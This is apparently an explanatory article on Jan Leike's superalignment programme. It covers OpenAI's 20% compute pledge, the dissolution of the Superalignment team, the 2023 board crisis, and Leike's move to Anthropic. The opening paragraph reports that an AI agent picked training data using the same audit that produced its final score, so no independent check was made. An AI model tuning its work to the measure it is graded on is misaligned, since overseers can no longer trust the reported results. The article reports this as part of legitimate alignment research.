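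One part of the study came close to Leike's bootstrapping plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is encouraging for a single small step, but Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same audit that produced the final score, so there was no independent check of the kind Leike wanted.

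In both experiments, people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and thought of new methods, so the results strongly support Leike's claim that AI could take over this work when success is easy to measure. They are much weaker evidence that AI can decide which problems matter or do research that nobody knows how to score. Anthropic warned that the April result did not mean its models were general-purpose alignment scientists.

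Wen and colleagues found that checking the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have, as Leike had predicted. They think people's main job will be designing good tests. They also expect that agents rewarded only for high scores will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to judge research that has no clear score, but those methods would first have to work reliably on many tasks.

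## What Leike said about OpenAI in 2023 and why Leike left in 2024

Leike did his part of this later research at Anthropic. At OpenAI, Superalignment lasted ten months of its planned four years. Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving the company, and Leike resigned within hours. On 17 May, Leike explained why in a series of posts on X (formerly Twitter). The same day, news broke that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

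In those posts, Leike described a very different company from the one he had described to Filan and Wiblin. But he gave both interviews at the start of the project. He spoke to Wiblin about two weeks after the announcement, when he could only predict how OpenAI would treat his team.

### The 20% pledge

Leike told Filan that one of his team's main bets was to "turn compute into alignment". With more computing power, a critique model could write many critiques and pass on only the best, automated interpretability could cover larger models, and the team could run more copies of an automated researcher. OpenAI chose 20% because it wanted a figure large enough to show it was serious but small enough that it could still train leading models. Leike thought the pledge might exceed all other investment in alignment combined.

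The pledge covered 20% of the computing power that OpenAI already had or had ordered by July 2023, and nothing it bought later. One of Wiblin's listeners pointed out that this share would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and 1,000 by mid-2027, the promised 20 units would fall from 20% of the total to 2%. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and that the increase was much more than threefold.

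He also told 80,000 Hours that the computing power was for solving the problem, not necessarily for his team. If the team found a good method, another group with more experience of large-scale training might use much of the computing power. Leike did not know whether they would need all of it, since none of their methods was ready to run at scale. If they needed more, he was "pretty confident" that they would get it if they had a good plan. He thought "we've mostly won" if all that remained was to ask for more GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

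In May 2024 Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Four days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which cited six people familiar with the team's work. All six said the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. According to these sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for flex capacity, even though the team had far less than its promised share. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

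According to a summary by the newsletter Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation reported in April 2026 that the Superalignment team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

OpenAI could interpret its pledge in more than one way. One of Kahn's sources said that the company never told the team how it would count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI still had three years to keep its promise when the team broke up. The pledge was also for the problem rather than for a particular team, so other teams' work could count towards it. But neither point explains why OpenAI kept refusing extra capacity to the team it had set up to do the work.

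Kahn's sources were anonymous, so their account is harder to check, but it fits what Leike wrote under his own name. Some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back former employees' shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

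The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Leike's confidence in the summer of 2023 may have been reasonable if the shortage came later, but if it was there all along, OpenAI never gave the project the support he described. The team still published its weak-to-strong experiments that December, but one source said its more ambitious ideas stalled.

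### Competing with products

In 2023 Leike saw the pledge as a sign that OpenAI was "actually really serious about this problem", because nobody had forced the company to make it. When Wiblin asked for the best arguments against his approach, Leike raised the competing incentives of a lab that might want to release a system too early. But he said AI labs were still "one of the best places to do this work". His team had been able to work on GPT-4 before its release, and labs had both the money and an incentive to spend it on alignment.

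RLHF was the clearest example of that incentive. It made models more useful to customers, so companies invested in it. Leike estimated that the number of people working on it at OpenAI had grown from three or five to more than 100 in two years. The incentive was much weaker for Superalignment, which was preparing for systems that did not exist yet. Leike accepted that some of its research would have no commercial value, so it would have to compete for computing power with products customers were already paying for.

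In March 2023, Leike asked on Twitter whether it was wise to "scramble to deeply integrate large language models everywhere in the economy". A couple of days later, OpenAI introduced plugins that connected GPT-4 to outside services. 80,000 Hours asked Leike whether this pointed to a disagreement within OpenAI. He said that plugins allowed nothing that developers could not already do, and that he had wanted to warn people that the technology was immature. But he thought it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later.

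By May 2024 the disagreement was public. Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research, but that he had long disagreed with its leaders about its "core priorities" and they had finally reached "a breaking point". The same day, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quoted his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years. He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment. Because he wrote of "years", the complaint seems to cover the period of the interviews, but it is unclear whether he already held this view then or came to it later.

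In his 2024 posts, Leike objected to OpenAI's earlier decisions about what it worked on and how much it spent. He did not accuse the company of releasing a particular system against its alignment experts' advice, so his complaint differed from the billion-dollar scenario he had described to Filan, in which uneasy experts hold up a release. The two are connected because his remedy for that scenario was to get very good at measuring how aligned a system is, which takes research. If a company neglects this research, its experts are more likely to have only inconclusive tests when they have to decide about a release.

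### Who could stop a release

In 2023, Wiblin asked Leike what would happen if he told others at OpenAI that alignment was unsolved and they ignored him for commercial reasons or because of internal politics. Leike said the decision would not be up to him. OpenAI held safety reviews before it released a model, and its board had "the last say". The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, so it could block a release that would have made money.

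Leike wanted independent auditors to check both how dangerous OpenAI's models were and whether his team had succeeded in aligning them. He told Filan that his team was badly placed to audit the models because it was part of OpenAI, and people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Sutskever, who was on the board, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. Most of OpenAI's employees then threatened in an open letter to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Within days Altman was chief executive again, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

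On 20 November, Leike also said publicly that the board should resign. His name was not on the employees' letter when it had 702 signatures.

The dispute was about Altman's conduct, not whether to release a dangerous model. Former directors explained their reasons under oath in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, as reported in Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In March 2024, OpenAI had announced that an outside law firm had reviewed the events and found nothing that required Altman's removal. According to Tech Brew, the review produced no written report.

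The crisis therefore did not directly test the veto Leike had described, but it showed that the board's legal authority was not enough when most of the staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, opposed its decision. A board that blocked a profitable release might meet the same resistance. But it could point to a specific danger, so it might also find more support among employees than the 2023 board, which barely explained itself. By the end of November, however, most of the directors who had been willing to overrule Altman had left the board.

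### The end of the team

According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return and played no further part in running Superalignment, despite reports that he was leading it remotely. This left the team without the only member who had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Sutskever did not complain about any of this when he resigned in May. He wrote that he expected the company to build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a single AI system about as capable as a person at almost everything.) His farewell does not support Leike's criticism, but a polite goodbye is weak evidence of what he thought. A month later he cofounded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only aim is to build superintelligence safely.

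Altman publicly thanked Leike, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and promised a longer answer, which he and Brockman published on 18 May. They wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", and that this would take rigorous testing, strong security and "a very tight feedback loop". They said they would accept a later release if a model took longer to reach the company's safety standard, and promised to continue safety research on different timescales.

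Leike agreed with part of this approach. He also preferred experiments to theory, and he had told Filan that his team's methods should be useful on GPT-5 if they were any good. But his team was meant to work on problems that could not show up in tests of current models. Kahn understood the reply to mean that OpenAI would focus much more on testing the models it was developing than on working out how to make future ones safe. Altman and Brockman did not mention the 20% pledge.

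OpenAI moved the roughly 25 people still on the team to other research groups. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The 2023 interviews contain arguments for and against the change. Leike had said that one reason to be at OpenAI was that he could work closely with its other teams more easily, and much of the company's alignment work had already moved to product teams after ChatGPT's success. But he had kept Superalignment separate so that it could concentrate on future systems. Without its own team, that research could more easily lose out to urgent work on the next product.

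Some of the team's work continued. OpenAI published the CriticGPT paper, which Leike had co-written, in June 2024, and put another cofounder, John Schulman, in charge of alignment research. By August, Schulman had left too. Fortune (2024) reported that other safety researchers had also left, including Collin Burns, who had led the work on generalization, and Steven Bills, who had worked on explaining GPT-2's neurons.

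### The same research at Anthropic

On 28 May 2024 Leike announced on X that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

In this announcement Leike did not compare Anthropic with OpenAI, on safety or otherwise. His complaints about priorities and computing power explain why he left OpenAI, but not why he chose Anthropic over another lab. He had already named Anthropic in 2023, when 80,000 Hours asked where people should apply if they could not join his team. He also named Google DeepMind and academic groups at Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford. He knew Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from their early work on RLHF.

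The three subjects he named had been central to his programme at OpenAI. The main omission was interpretability, which already had its own team at Anthropic. Unlike the public promises at OpenAI, his announcement set no deadline and did not mention any share of the company's computing power. Anthropic also sells AI models, so the competing incentives he had discussed with Wiblin exist there too. By joining Anthropic, Leike stuck to his view that the companies building the most advanced systems are a good place to work on aligning them.

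Some of his former colleagues also moved to Anthropic. Schulman joined in August 2024, and so did Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had already left OpenAI and later co-wrote the study in which AI agents worked on ten alignment failures. As of 2026, Leike leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and is still trying to build an automated alignment researcher that people can trust.
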